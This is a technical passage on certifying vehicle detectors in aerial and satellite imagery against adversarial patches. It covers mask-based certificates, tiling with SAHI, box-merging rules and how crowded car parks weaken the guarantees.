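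The network never lets a feature count against an object, so the worst an attacker can do is reduce a feature's contribution to zero. To certify a car, the procedure sets every feature within reach of the patch to zero and checks whether the remaining marks inside the car's box still form a cluster. If each feature covers an area of image r pixels wide and the features are d pixels apart, a patch p pixels wide can corrupt

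⌈(p + r − 1)/d⌉

features along each axis. Suppose that r is 17 and d is 8. The car at 0.1 m per pixel then influences up to 40 features, and the 12-pixel patch corrupts up to 16 of them. At 0.3 m, the car influences up to 12, and a patch of 5 by 4 pixels can corrupt nine. The three that are left might not count as a cluster even if all of them point clearly to a car. DetectorGuard's certified recall against over-patches was already low on everyday photographs, where most objects are much larger than this.

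### Certifying an image after it arrives

MRCert, by Zhou and colleagues, can certify an image that already contains a patch, provided there is at most one. It first classifies the image under every pair of masks. If all the labels match the unmasked image's label, it treats the image as clean. Otherwise, it looks for a mask under which the label stays the same when any two further masks are added, and treats that mask as having removed the patch.

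To certify the result, MRCert has to allow for one more patch beyond any already in the image. For a clean image, the predicted label must be the same under every combination of three masks, while for a patched image there must be one mask whose label doesn't change when any three others are added, making four in total. Certifying a clean image together with all its patched versions requires the correct label under every combination of four masks. On ImageNet images 224 pixels wide, MRCert met this condition for 38.7% of images with 16-pixel patches and 15.6% with 32-pixel patches.

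On the example crop, three 20-pixel masks can cover all 45 columns of the centred car. If the car sits five pixels higher, they hide it entirely. Masks 12 pixels wide would always leave some of the car visible, but there are about 2.6 trillion ways to choose four of them. A guarantee for incoming images would be very useful for aerial surveillance, but a car this size is too small to get one.

### Proving that a tile contains a vehicle

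Sometimes it is enough to know that a larger image contains at least one vehicle. PatchDEMUX, by Jacob and colleagues, certifies such claims. It treats a classifier that can return several labels as a set of yes-or-no classifiers, one per label, and protects each with PatchCleanser.

On COCO photographs with a 2% patch, its certified average precision was 44.9%, compared with 85.3% on clean images. Jacob and colleagues attribute part of the gap to COCO's many small objects, which the masks can easily cover. About three points of the certified figure come from taking into account that one patch cannot be in two places. If "car" is vulnerable only to a patch in one corner and "person" only to a patch in another, the attacker can affect at most one of the two labels.

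A tile with several vehicles is easier to certify than a tile with one, because hiding a single car doesn't change the fact that the tile contains a vehicle. For the same reason, the certificate gives very little information about a full car park. It would be more useful for searching empty desert than for counting traffic.

Settings that work for photographs may also fail here. Reducing the number of masks from 36 to 16 lowered PatchDEMUX's performance on COCO by at most two points. On the 64-pixel crop, each of the 16 masks would have to be 25 pixels wide, and two of them could hide 41 of the centred car's 45 columns.

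### Labels for every pixel

Segmentation models work on the full image, so they don't need crops. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) proposes Demasked Smoothing, the first patch certificate for these models. It masks parts of the image, uses a second model to fill them in with a guess, and runs an ordinary segmentation model on the result. The masked parts must be filled in because the segmentation model has to label those pixels too.

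The version that guarantees the label divides the image into columns as wide as the patch. With five masked copies, each keeps every fifth column, and the rest is filled in by inpainting. A patch can overlap at most two columns, so it can affect at most two copies. If all five copies agree on a pixel's label without an attack, at least three will still give that label under attack, which is enough to win the majority vote.

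When the columns are 12 pixels wide, an upright car, which is 18 pixels across, touches at most three of them. At least two of the five copies therefore show none of the car, and the painting model would have to generate it from its surroundings. A sideways car touches four or five columns, depending on its position. If it touches four, one copy shows none of it. If it touches five, as a centred car does, one copy may still show only three of its 45 pixel columns. It therefore seems unlikely that all five copies would be labelled "vehicle".

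The other version gives a warning instead. It slides a single blanked column across the image and certifies a pixel if its label never changes. This always leaves 33 columns of the sideways car visible, or six of the upright one, which is much more promising. However, it raised false alarms for about 20% of correctly labelled pixels in clean images.

The headline results are averages over pixels. On ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes, the alarm version certified 63.6% of pixels against a 1% patch. But certified recall averaged over classes was only 32.6%, and it was 57.3% for classes that fill more than a fifth of the images they appear in, such as road and sky. The version that guarantees the label, tested against a 0.5% patch, certified 46.2% of pixels, with certified recall of 13.0% averaged over classes and 41.3% for the large classes.

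The gap could be far wider in an overhead scene. In an image 1024 pixels square at 0.1 m per pixel, 100 example cars take up 7.7% of the pixels, so a model that certified all of the ground and none of the cars would score 92%. With the same number of cars at 0.3 m per pixel, it would score 99%. Reporting recall for the vehicle class alone is better, but a lorry of 12 by 2.5 m still counts as much as almost four cars.

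The result converts easily into one for whole vehicles. Every certified pixel is safe against every permitted patch, so all the certified pixels on a car are safe at the same time. Their share of the car's area is therefore a guaranteed minimum, and a car can count as certified if that share is high enough. Yatsura and colleagues say small objects are fundamentally difficult because a patch can cover them completely. They also chose vertical columns partly because these work well in scenes with a horizon, which images from directly overhead lack.

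### Where each method stops working

A lone sideways car no longer than the length in the table's last column can fail through geometry alone, either because the masks can hide it completely or because too few views contain it. These lengths are for a 12-pixel patch, a 64-pixel crop and a car no taller than the masks. Recognition will usually fail before a car gets this small.

| Method | What it guarantees | Cost per crop | Length at which it can fail |
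|---|---|---|---|
| Column voting | Correct label | 64 runs | 44 pixels |
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | Correct label | 36 runs if the labels agree; 666 to certify | 38 pixels |
| CertMask, 20-pixel masks | A mask covers every patch; no proof of the label | 64 runs for single coverage | 20 pixels |
| PatchCensor, 36 masks | Unchanged label or a warning | 37 runs | 20 pixels |
| HiCert, 36 masks | Correct label or a warning | 37 runs | 20 pixels, unless it warns on the clean crop |
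| DetectorGuard | Part of the car detected, or a warning | One detector run and one feature network | When the remaining features form no cluster |
| PatchDEMUX, 36 masks | At least one vehicle is present | As PatchCleanser | 38 pixels for a lone vehicle |
| MRCert, 36 masks | Correct label, even if a patch is already present | Up to about 67,000 mask combinations | 56 pixels if clean, 64 if patched |
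| Demasked Smoothing, five copies | Each certified pixel keeps its label | 5 painting and segmentation runs | 48 pixels |
| Demasked Smoothing with warnings | Each certified pixel keeps its label or triggers a warning | 53 painting runs and 54 segmentation runs | 12 pixels |

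## Tiling large images without losing the guarantee

An overhead scene can be 10,000 pixels wide, while many detectors take inputs about 640 pixels wide. Shrinking the scene to fit would leave the example car 1 pixel long at 0.3 m per pixel and 3 pixels long at 0.1 m. Software therefore usually cuts the scene into overlapping tiles and runs the detector on each one. Tiling helps certification because a patch can change the detector's output only for tiles that contain part of it. The software can easily lose that benefit when it combines the results.

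The accuracy gains and running times cited below were measured, while the per-tile guarantee, the overlap rules and the counts of tiles, runs and duplicate boxes are derived from geometry. Nobody appears to have published a certified recall for a tiled detector.

### How sliced detection works

The best-known tool is SAHI, from *Slicing Aided Hyper Inference and Fine-tuning for Small Object Detection* (Akyon, Altinuc and Temizel, 2022). It cuts the image into overlapping tiles, resizes each one and runs the detector on it, then converts the boxes back to the full image's coordinates and removes duplicates. By default it also runs the detector once on the whole image to catch objects too large for one tile, according to SAHI's *How Sliced Inference Works*.

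On VisDrone's drone images, this raised average precision (AP) by about five points for each of three detectors, for example from 25.8% to 31.0%. When Akyon and colleagues also trained the detectors on tiles, AP rose to between 38.5% and 43.5%. On xView's satellite images, AP rose from about 2% to between 17% and 21%. The xView gain combines the effects of tiled training and tiled detection, since the baseline had neither.

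In *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?*, Becker, Bayer and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons overstate the benefit of tiling because the baseline usually processes a shrunken image. On VisDrone, whose images are typically about 1,360 pixels wide, a detector trained and run at 2,048 pixels beat a 1,280-pixel detector with tiles by 2.8 to 3.5 points. On DOTA, whose images are several thousand pixels wide and were too large for the team to train on at full size, adding tiles to a 2,048-pixel pass gained 0.7 to 5.5 points, or 4.3 to 5.6 with a better way of merging the results.

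Certification is a reason to tile even moderately sized images, because tiles confine a patch's effect to a small part of the scene. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) made a patch that suppressed virtually every detection in an image, including detections of objects far from the patch. Lian and colleagues report that one patch outside the targets can affect every target of the same class in an aerial image.

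### What tiles contribute to a proof

If a tile contains none of the patch, the attack doesn't change its pixels. A detector that receives only those pixels returns the same boxes with or without the attack, so we don't need to prove anything about the detector itself.

Suppose each tile is T pixels wide and overlaps the next by O pixels. The tiles on either side of any given tile are then T − 2O pixels apart, and a patch has to span that gap to touch both. A patch p pixels wide therefore touches at most two tiles along each axis, or four in total, if

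2O ≤ T − p + 1

For a small patch, this allows any overlap up to just under half the tile. With 512-pixel tiles and the 20% overlap that SAHI's guide suggests as a starting point, the overlap O is 102 pixels and a new tile starts every 410 pixels. Away from the edges of the scene, a poster covering 5 by 4 pixels touches one tile in 55% of positions, two in 38% and four in 7%. Four neighbouring tiles cover less than 1% of a scene 10,000 pixels square, and the poster cannot change detections from tiles it does not touch.

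The limit can fail at the edge of the scene. Covering 10,000 pixels takes 25 tiles, and the last one would extend 352 pixels past the edge. If the software moves that tile back inside, it overlaps its neighbour by 454 pixels, and a patch there can touch three tiles along one axis. *Adaptive Slicing-Assisted Hyper Inference for Enhanced Small Object Detection in High-Resolution Imagery* (2026) notes that SAHI's edge tiles often overlap excessively. The paper's method instead sets the number of tiles and calculates their size. Starting the 25 tiles at even intervals of 395 or 396 pixels also solves the problem, without adding tiles.

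Tiling also extends a one-patch certificate to scenes with several patches. If ObjectSeeker certifies a car within its tile, the certificate holds as long as that tile contains at most one patch, regardless of the rest of the scene. In principle, the scene could contain 625 patches, one per tile. But a tile is 154 m wide at 0.3 m per pixel and 51 m wide at 0.1 m, so one tile could easily contain several cars with patches. Two patches are certain not to share a tile only if at least 511 pixels separate them along one axis.

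Tiling cannot separate a car from a poster on its roof, because every tile that contains the whole car also contains the poster. But it brings ObjectSeeker's lines closer together, from 34 pixels apart in a 1,024-pixel image to 17 in a 512-pixel tile. At 0.1 m per pixel, two or three vertical lines then cross the 45-pixel car, and the poster can straddle only one of them. Some mask therefore always hides the poster and leaves at least 6 of the car's pixel columns visible. With 34-pixel spacing, at most 29% of such cars could pass. At 0.3 m per pixel, the car fits between two lines even after tiling, so the default setting still certifies none of these cars unless the detector can infer them from their surroundings.

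Tiling also increases the poster's share of the detector's input image, from 0.00002% of the scene to 0.008% of a tile. The poster still hides the same share of the car, but at 0.3 m per pixel, a square patch covering 1% of the image shrinks from 300 m wide for the scene to 15 m for a tile.

### When one tile can affect another

The guarantee requires the output for each tile to depend only on that tile's pixels. Several common design choices break this condition.

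One is normalisation across tiles. Many networks rescale their internal values with a mean and a variance. Fixed values from training are safe, but some systems recalculate them from the images they are currently processing, in order to adapt to new conditions. A value x in one tile then becomes

(x − μ) / σ

where μ and σ depend on every tile in the batch. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) uses this formula to work out how changing one input can alter the prediction for another. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, forced a chosen label on about 90% of the inputs that carried a trigger, while other predictions stayed close to normal. They attacked image classifiers and made small changes across whole images, so their results support the mechanism but do not show that a roof poster could exploit it.

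Adjusting contrast across the scene creates the same dependence. If software scales brightness to the darkest and brightest pixels in the scene, one white pixel on a poster can change every tile. Fixed brightness limits avoid this.

The whole-image pass is another weak point, because it always contains the patch. The pass doesn't lower recall if the software only adds its boxes to the output, but most merging methods also let them compete with boxes from the tiles. SCAHI, the merging method that Becker and colleagues propose, averages the evidence from the whole-image pass and the tiles. If both give a car a score of 0.8 and a patch then suppresses the whole-image result, the car's score falls to 0.4, even if its own tile is clean.

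Switching off the whole-image pass removes this problem and appears to sacrifice little accuracy for cars. For detectors trained on tiles, Akyon and colleagues found that the pass added at most 0.4 points of AP on VisDrone and slightly reduced AP on xView.

Choosing tiles by their content is also unsafe. *ROI-Gated SAHI* (2026) saves computation with a lightweight first stage that finds regions with objects and skips background. A patch that makes this stage classify a car as background would keep the detector from processing the tile, and a certificate for the detector would not cover that failure.

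Such a stage can miss small objects even without an attack. *A Multi-Module Object Detection System Based on Deep Neural Networks* (Kos, 2025) tests a system that runs a segmentation model on low-resolution images to find promising regions. For the smallest objects in a maritime dataset, AP was 23.7%, compared with 31.7% when the system also used the positions of objects it had tracked in earlier frames. However, tracking lets a patch in one frame influence which regions the system examines in the next.

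It is safer to choose tiles using information that the attacker cannot alter through the image. For example, *Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning* (2025) adjusts the tile size to the drone's altitude. A defender could also use an existing map to skip open water.

### Vehicles on a seam

A car that crosses the edge of a tile may be too incomplete to recognise, so at least one tile has to contain all of it. If the upright box around the car is at most L pixels long on either side, this requires

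O ≥ L − 1

To see why, consider the last tile that starts at or before the car's left edge. The car begins at most T − O − 1 pixels into that tile, so it fits if T − O − 1 + L ≤ T. *Deep Mangoes* (2019), which counts fruit in photographs of trees, also requires at least one tile to contain the whole object.

Detectors also use an object's surroundings, so it makes sense to add a margin of m pixels on each side, which raises the required overlap to L + 2m − 1. The table uses a margin of 16 pixels, the distance within which *From Full Boards to Tiny Defects* (2026) treats a detection as sensitive to the tile edge. The overlaps in the table allow for vehicles at any angle and for misalignment with the pixel grid.

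| Vehicle | Ground sample distance | Overlap without margin | Overlap with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 4.5 × 1.8 m | 0.3 m | 17 pixels | 49 pixels |
| Car, 4.5 × 1.8 m | 0.1 m | 49 pixels | 81 pixels |
| Lorry, 12 × 2.5 m | 0.3 m | 41 pixels | 73 pixels |
| Lorry, 12 × 2.5 m | 0.1 m | 123 pixels | 155 pixels |

An overlap of 102 pixels is enough for all of these except the lorry at 0.1 m per pixel. It increases the number of tiles for the scene from 400 to 625. If the only targets are cars at 0.3 m per pixel, an overlap of 49 pixels is enough, which would bring the number of tiles to 484.

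Overlap also improves ordinary accuracy. On xView, a 25% overlap raised AP by 1.2 to 1.7 points in the tests by Akyon and colleagues.

### How a false box can delete a true one

Overlapping tiles produce duplicate boxes, which most software removes by non-maximum suppression (NMS). NMS keeps the box with the highest confidence and discards any box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, often an IoU of 0.5. Suppose the detector finds a car in a clean tile with a confidence of 0.8. The car also lies in a neighbouring tile that contains a patch, and the attacker makes the detector return a false box there with a confidence of 0.99. NMS can then delete the true box, even though it came from a clean tile.

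Part of the guarantee still holds if NMS compares only boxes of the same class and measures overlap by IoU. With an IoU threshold of t, a false box can suppress the true one only by covering more than a fraction t of its area. If more than 1 − t of the true box lies inside the car, the false box must then cover part of the car, by the same argument that Xiang and colleagues use for ObjectSeeker's filter. The car therefore still has a loose detection.

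However, the car may no longer count as found under ordinary scoring. Suppose both boxes are the same size as the 15-pixel car, with the true box 2 pixels too far right and the false box 4 pixels further right. The two boxes have an IoU of 0.58, so NMS keeps only the false one. The false box has an IoU of 0.43 with the car, which is a miss at the usual threshold of 0.5.

Other merging rules can do more damage:

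- Some software divides the shared area by the area of the smaller box instead of using IoU. One large false box can then delete every car inside it. On clean images, Becker and colleagues found this the best rule for merging boxes. IoU often fails to remove fragments of objects that cross a seam, because a fragment overlaps the full box too little.
- The default setting in SAHI's *Combine* module ignores class labels when merging. With NMS, a false "building" box could delete a car and leave nothing with the right label.
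- *Scalable Detection of Fossil Palynomorphs in Multifocal Digital Microscopy Images* (2026) links overlapping boxes from different tiles into groups and keeps only the most confident box in each group. A chain of false boxes, each shifted by 4 pixels, could connect a car to a more confident box 16 pixels away on bare road. The attacker would need a patch that touches at least two tiles, because boxes from the same tile do not link directly.
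- *Deep Mangoes* removes the smaller of two matching boxes, so a larger false box could delete a true one whatever its confidence.
- A limit on the number of detections can also remove true boxes. The VisDrone tests by Akyon and colleagues and by Becker and colleagues kept at most 500 per image. If a deployed system applied that limit to a whole scene, 500 confident false boxes from one tile could displace every true box.

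Attackers can produce false boxes in large numbers. In *Daedalus*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2019) made boxes that evade NMS and raised the share of false detections to 99.9%. They report that the attack also works with printed posters. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) added phantom objects that slowed NMS while preserving the real detections. Neither attack aimed to delete a box from another tile, so the failures above are inferred from the merging rules rather than from experiments.

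### Merging rules that keep the guarantee

Keeping every box from every tile is the simplest safe rule. A detection from a clean tile is never discarded, and a car in an overlap counts as certified if any of its tiles certifies it. But at 0.3 m per pixel, the example car lies wholly inside 1.5 tiles on average. A detector that finds every car would return 150 boxes for 100 cars, which limits precision to 0.67 even without an attack.

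Removing exact copies of a box is safe because one copy remains. *Group Evidence Matters* (2025) similarly removes duplicates by comparing a simple hash of each box's coordinates and label. This method cannot remove duplicates whose coordinates differ noticeably.

A second option assigns each part of the ground to one tile. The software divides the scene into squares 410 pixels wide, one in the middle of each tile, and keeps a box only if its centre lies in the square of the tile that produced it. Tiles at the edge of the scene are also assigned the strip between their square and that edge. Boxes from clean tiles never compete with boxes from attacked ones. However, if two tiles place a car's centre slightly differently near a boundary, both or neither may report the car.

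*S3AD* (2023), which detects apples, uses a similar rule that discards boxes in a 100-pixel border around each tile. With an overlap of 102 pixels, that rule would leave strips 98 pixels wide where no tile reports any boxes.

Using the centre of the box also creates a problem when ObjectSeeker merges a certified box with false boxes that the attacker has added to the tile. The merged box still covers part of the car, but its centre may have moved into a neighbouring tile's square, in which case the software discards it.

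A safer version extends each square by half a car's length on all sides and keeps any box that touches the extended square. A car centred in the original square lies entirely inside the extended one, so any box that covers part of the car must touch the extended square. This produces more duplicates near the boundaries.

Joining overlapping boxes of the same class into one box is also safe for loose detections, because the joined box covers everything the original boxes covered. But in a car park, this can merge several vehicles into one box.

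The table gives the average output for 100 cars that are parallel to the image edges and away from the edges of the scene, assuming the detector finds every car. The higher figures in the first row include boxes around fragments of cars.

| Merging rule | Boxes at 0.3 m per pixel | Boxes at 0.1 m per pixel | What an attacked tile can do to a clean tile's box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all boxes | 150–162 | 138–175 | Nothing |
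| Keep boxes centred in the tile's square | About 100 | About 100 | Nothing |
| Keep boxes that touch the extended square | Up to 113 | Up to 141 | Nothing |
| Join overlapping boxes | About 100 if cars are well apart | About 100 if cars are well apart | Enlarge it |
| NMS by class and IoU | About 100, plus fragments | About 100, plus fragments | Replace it with a less accurate box |

An attacked tile can still add false boxes under every rule. The software should clip each box to its tile, which limits these false alarms to the tiles that contain the patch.

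SCAHI is not on the list because it averages results from neighbouring tiles where they overlap. Halfway across an overlap, each tile has half the weight, so suppressing the car in one tile halves the combined score. This makes SCAHI unsafe even without the whole-image pass. Leaving it out reduces performance, since it beat ordinary box merging on DOTA by 2.5 to 3.6 points for the three YOLO detectors tested with a 2,048-pixel pass.

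### The computation for a whole scene

ObjectSeeker's default setting needs 121 detector runs per tile, or 75,625 runs for a scene of 625 tiles. Becker and colleagues measured 4.8 milliseconds per run for a small YOLO model on one RTX 5090 graphics processor, using an input with roughly the same area as a 512-pixel tile. At that speed, the scene would take about six minutes, compared with three seconds without the defence.

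Parallel processing would help, because the runs are independent. Xiang and colleagues achieved a 6.6-fold speed-up with eight processors on everyday photographs, and the same speed-up here would reduce six minutes to about one. That may be acceptable for a satellite image that an analyst examines later, but it is too slow for live video.

The default is also too coarse for the smaller car, which needs lines 5 pixels apart if the poster is centred on the roof. This takes 409 runs per 512-pixel tile and 255,625 per scene, or about 20 minutes on one processor.

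### Enlarging tiles before detection

Detectors often miss objects that cover few pixels in their input, even when a person could recognise them. Becker and colleagues report that recall on VisDrone reached 50% at an object size of about 8.7 pixels and 75% at about 14.3 pixels, where size is the square root of width times height. The example car is 9.5 pixels in size at 0.3 m per pixel. Enlarging the tile to twice its width and height would raise that to 19 pixels, which might make the car considerably easier to detect.

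Enlarging the tile cannot restore the part of the car under the poster. A poster of 5 by 4 pixels leaves 70 of the car's 90 pixels uncovered. Doubling the tile's width and height makes the car cover 360 pixels, but all the useful ones come from the same 70. The occlusion ceiling may still rise, because the detector may make better use of the remaining detail, so the defender should measure the ceiling after enlarging. As with any resampling, the defender should apply the mask first.

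Enlargement can also make smaller tiles practical, and these need fewer lines for the same spacing on the ground. A 128-pixel tile with lines 5 pixels apart takes 101 runs. With an overlap of 26 pixels, the scene needs 9,604 such tiles and 970,004 runs, but each tile has a sixteenth of the area of a 512-pixel tile. The total number of pixels processed is about a quarter of the total for 512-pixel tiles with the same line spacing. If the software doubles the width and height of the small tiles, the two totals are about equal. If it quadruples them, the small tiles require processing nearly four times as many pixels as the 512-pixel tiles.

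The saving in time would be smaller unless the software processes many tiles at once. In tests by Becker and colleagues, processing nearly four times as many pixels took only 31% longer, so much of the time for a small input is fixed overhead. Smaller tiles also show less of the road and surroundings that help a detector recognise a car, and an overlap of 26 pixels is too narrow to ensure that a lorry appears whole in at least one tile.

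## Crowded scenes and what counts as a detection

At the usual setting of T = 0, a certificate guarantees only that the output will contain a box with the right label that touches the car, even if the box belongs to another car. On an empty road this hardly matters, because a box that touches a car is almost certainly there because of it. In a car park, a neighbouring car's box can satisfy the guarantee even if the car itself is not counted.

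### How a certified car goes missing

Suppose the example cars are parked at 45 degrees in bays 2.5 m wide, in a row that runs across the image. Most detectors draw upright boxes, with edges parallel to the image's edges. The upright box around each car is 4.45 m on each side. The cars' centres are 3.54 m apart along the row, so neighbouring boxes overlap by 0.92 m, and each neighbour's box covers about 21% of the target's.

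An attacker tapes the poster to the middle of the target's roof, and the detector no longer finds the car in the unmasked image. ObjectSeeker still has its masked copies. The poster takes up the middle 1.44 m of the box's width, so a vertical mask that removes it can leave at most 1.51 m of the box visible at one end. Suppose the detector recognises the end next to a neighbour and draws a full-height box 1.5 m wide. This partial box lies entirely inside the target's box, so the certification formula reduces to

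0.6 × 1.5 / 4.45 = 0.20

which is above zero, and the car passes for this poster position.

The filter then deletes any masked box if a box from the unmasked image covers more than 60% of it. The neighbour's box covers 0.92 m of the partial box's 1.5 m, or 61%, so the filter deletes the partial box and only the neighbour's box remains. That box covers 21% of the target, slightly more than the 20% required by the proof, so the guarantee holds even though the count is one short.

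The example holds for any width that a vertical mask can leave visible, because the neighbour's box makes the filter delete any partial box up to 1.53 m wide on the neighbour's side of the car. A box drawn tightly around the visible end would be only 2.8 m tall, but it would still pass the test, with a bound of 0.13, and the filter would still delete it. The car stays in the count if the detector also recognises it under a horizontal mask, where the neighbour's box covers only about a third of the visible end, or if the detector extends the partial box over the hidden part of the car, but the certificate requires neither.

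The orientation of the image also matters. If the bays are at right angles to the row and parallel to the image edges, the cars' boxes are 1.8 m wide and 0.7 m apart, so an accurate box around one car cannot delete its neighbour's. Rotating the same scene by 45 degrees makes each neighbour's box cover 36% of the target's.

### Why the rule accepts any overlap

Xiang and Mittal adopted this rule for DetectorGuard because a patch on an object may leave only a small part of it recognisable. They had self-driving cars in mind, where detecting part of a pedestrian is enough reason to stop. Xiang and colleagues kept the rule to compare their method fairly with DetectorGuard. Their view that T = 0 may be enough for counting is reasonable when objects are spaced apart, but not for this car park.

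DetectorGuard's alarm has a similar weakness, because each box accounts for all the signs of an object inside it, even those that come from a different object. In the published version, each feature depends on an area 33 pixels wide, and the features are 8 pixels apart. At 0.1 m per pixel, the boxes of the two neighbouring cars would account for every feature that depends on the car between them, so hiding that car may not set off the alarm.

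The results on the KITTI street scenes show that T = 0 is a weak requirement. With YOLOR, certified recall against far-patches was 82.3% at a clean recall of 80%, so at least 2.3% of the objects were certified even though ordinary scoring counted them as missed before any attack. Some of these objects probably had loose boxes. Others may have been certified because of a different vehicle's box, which is easier on KITTI because the experiment put all types of vehicle into one class.

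The same thing can happen in the car park. Suppose the detector misses one dark car even in a clean image, and the poster is on another car in the row. A mask that removes the poster can leave only the near end of a neighbouring car visible beside the dark one. A 1.5 m box around that end has 61% of its area inside the dark car's box. The test requires only 40%, so the dark car is certified even though the detector never finds it.

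DetectorGuard's certification procedure avoids this by first checking that the detector finds the object in the clean image. Adding that check to ObjectSeeker would keep certified recall from exceeding clean recall, but it would not help the car whose partial box the filter deletes.

### Stricter rules for each car

The table compares several rules for the row of cars at 45 degrees. The second column gives the patch positions with a published certificate.

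| A detection must have | Published certificate | Can one box count for two cars? |
|---|---|---|
| Any overlap with the car (T = 0) | Patches anywhere | Yes |
| More than 21% of the car's box (T = 0.21) | Patches anywhere, for fewer objects | Yes, if it surrounds both |
| An IoU above 0.5, with upright boxes | Far-patches only | Yes, if it surrounds both |
| An IoU above 0.5, with boxes that turn with the car | None found for patches | No |
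| A separate box for each car | None found for patches | No |

Setting T to 0.21 means that an accurate box around a neighbour no longer counts as finding the target, but it also rules out the certificate in this example. The largest end that a single mask can leave visible is 34% of the target's box, which gives a bound of 0.203, which is below T. The car could pass only if the detector drew a box larger than the visible part. When the bays are at right angles to the row and the image is turned by 45 degrees, T must be at least 0.36, and the masked box must cover 61% of the target.

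Raising the filter's limit from 60% to 80% would raise the bound for the visible end to 0.27 and stop the neighbour's box from deleting the partial box. It would also leave more duplicate boxes on clean images. The limit matters more at higher T. On VOC photographs with T = 0.2, Xiang and colleagues found that certified recall fell drastically as they lowered the limit.

IoU is a better measure because it penalises boxes that are too large. ObjectSeeker's IoU version separates the masked boxes that lie more than 5% of the image's width and height from the mask. The detector sees these objects whole, so its boxes for the same object nearly coincide, and the software can remove duplicates by IoU. If one box removes another only when their IoU exceeds τ, the box that remains has an IoU with the labelled object of more than

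(τB − (1 − τ)C) / (A + B + C)

where B is the area that the masked box shares with the object, A is the rest of the object and C is the rest of the masked box. Xiang and colleagues used τ = 0.8 and required the result to exceed 0.5. If a car of 15 by 6 pixels is parallel to the image edges, the masked box can be 2 pixels out along its length or 1 pixel out across its width. At 0.1 m per pixel, the limits are 8 and 3 pixels.

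This version covers only far-patches, so it does not apply to a poster on an adjacent car. A poster on the target itself is even harder to handle, because any mask that covers the poster also covers part of the car. If the poster is centred on a car parallel to the image edges, the mask leaves 37% of the car's length uncovered at each end. A box around either end has an IoU of at most 0.37 with the box around the whole car.

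The choice of rule can also change which detector looks safer. Against far-patches on VOC, certified recall at T = 0 was about nine points higher with Swin than with YOLOR. When the rule required an IoU above 0.5, certified recall was 34.9% with Swin and 48.3% with YOLOR.

If a detection requires an IoU above 0.5, one predicted box cannot count for two cars whose labelled boxes do not overlap, because more than half of its area would have to lie inside each labelled box. In the row at 45 degrees, however, neighbouring labelled boxes do overlap, and a single box around two neighbours has an IoU of 0.56 with each. A threshold of 0.6 would exclude it.

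Boxes rotated to align with each car would avoid the problem, because cars in neighbouring bays don't overlap. The IoA proof uses only areas, so it should also work for rotated boxes, as long as the merging step returns a shape that contains every box it joins. But the visible end of a car may be nearly square, which would make its angle hard to estimate.

*COMMIT* (2024) has the closest existing certificate, which is for three-dimensional boxes with a rotation angle. It finds a range for each number that describes the box and calculates the lowest IoU those ranges allow. The certificate covers changes such as turning or moving an object, but not patches. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) also bounds the IoU, by passing ranges of values through the network, and tests the method on runways seen during landing and on handwritten digits.

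Range methods would have to be very precise for small cars. If each edge of a 15 by 6 pixel box can be off by 1 pixel, the IoU can fall to 0.58, and if each edge can be off by 2 pixels, it can fall to 0.24. The ranges would probably be much wider than that if every pixel in a patch could take any value.

### What crowding does to the masks

A line across an everyday photograph usually cuts a few objects, but a 512-pixel tile at 0.3 m per pixel can fit a row of 43 cars parked at 45 degrees, and one horizontal line can cut all of them. ObjectSeeker hides each side of the line in turn, so that line produces up to 86 partial cars. With lines 5 pixels apart, about three cross the row and produce about 260 partial cars.

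On a clean image, the filter removes most of the resulting boxes, because each car's full box covers its own parts. It can fail when the detector mistakes the ends of two cars for one vehicle. In bays parallel to the image edges, a box around two neighbouring bonnets is 4.3 m wide. Each car's box covers only 42% of this box, so the extra box stays and the count is too high. ObjectSeeker's high confidence threshold for masked boxes should remove some of these errors, but no published test measures how many remain in a full car park.

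Merging has the opposite effect. ObjectSeeker joins two masked boxes if one covers at least about 90% of the other, and it also joins boxes linked through a third. Suppose a patch hides two neighbouring cars in the unmasked image, so only masked boxes remain for both. In the row at 45 degrees, a partial box less than 1.02 m wide on the shared side lies almost entirely inside the neighbour's full box, so ObjectSeeker merges the two cars into one detection. A single box that spans several cars can join all their boxes. Xiang and colleagues report that changing the merging settings altered clean performance by only about 0.2% and did not affect the guarantee. However, their photographs were much less crowded, and merging cannot break a guarantee that requires only some overlap.

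None of this matters much to someone who only needs to know whether vehicles are present. An extra box appears where there are already cars, and a merged box still shows at least one.

### Guaranteeing a number of cars

Certified recall at T = 0 guarantees almost nothing about the count. ObjectSeeker's proof assumes the attacker can choose every box in the unmasked image. One false "car" box over the whole car park would cover every masked box, and the filter would delete them all. If the attacker also suppressed the other boxes in the unmasked image, the output would be a single box. That box would cover every car completely, so every certificate would still hold.

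A real poster may not be able to do this, but the proof doesn't exclude it. Xiang and colleagues describe a related loophole. A system that raises alarms could instead return one image-sized box for each class, and its certified recall would stay the same. They think the eventual goal should be a list of boxes in which every real object has a high IoU with at least one box.

The software could guarantee a minimum count by running the detector on each masked copy and reporting the largest number of boxes found in any one copy. At least one mask removes the poster, so the attack cannot change the boxes in that copy. During testing, the defender would match boxes to labelled cars one to one, so that no box counts twice. The guarantee would be weak with ObjectSeeker's half-image masks, because if the poster is in the middle of 100 evenly spread cars, the best copy without the poster shows only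 about 50 of them. Small rectangular masks would hide only the few cars they touch, but they need tens of thousands of detector runs per image. The attacker could still inflate the count with false boxes.

Jacob and colleagues apply another improvement to labels, using the fact that one patch cannot be in two places at once. It raised certified precision on COCO from 51.0% to 56.0% at a certified recall of 50%.

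The same reasoning works for cars. Let vᵢ(r) be 1 if the certificate for car i fails when the patch is at r, and 0 otherwise. The most cars that a single patch can take out of the guarantee at once is

max over r of Σ vᵢ(r)

Suppose each of 100 cars is vulnerable only to a poster on its own roof. Certified recall is zero because it counts only cars whose detection is guaranteed for every poster position, even though at least 99 cars keep their guarantee wherever a single poster is placed. For counting cars, the largest number that one poster can defeat at once is more useful. ObjectSeeker's procedure stops checking a car at the first position that fails, so to find this number it would have to check every position and record each failure. The detection rule would also have to require a separate box for each car, because otherwise one box could satisfy the guarantees for several cars.

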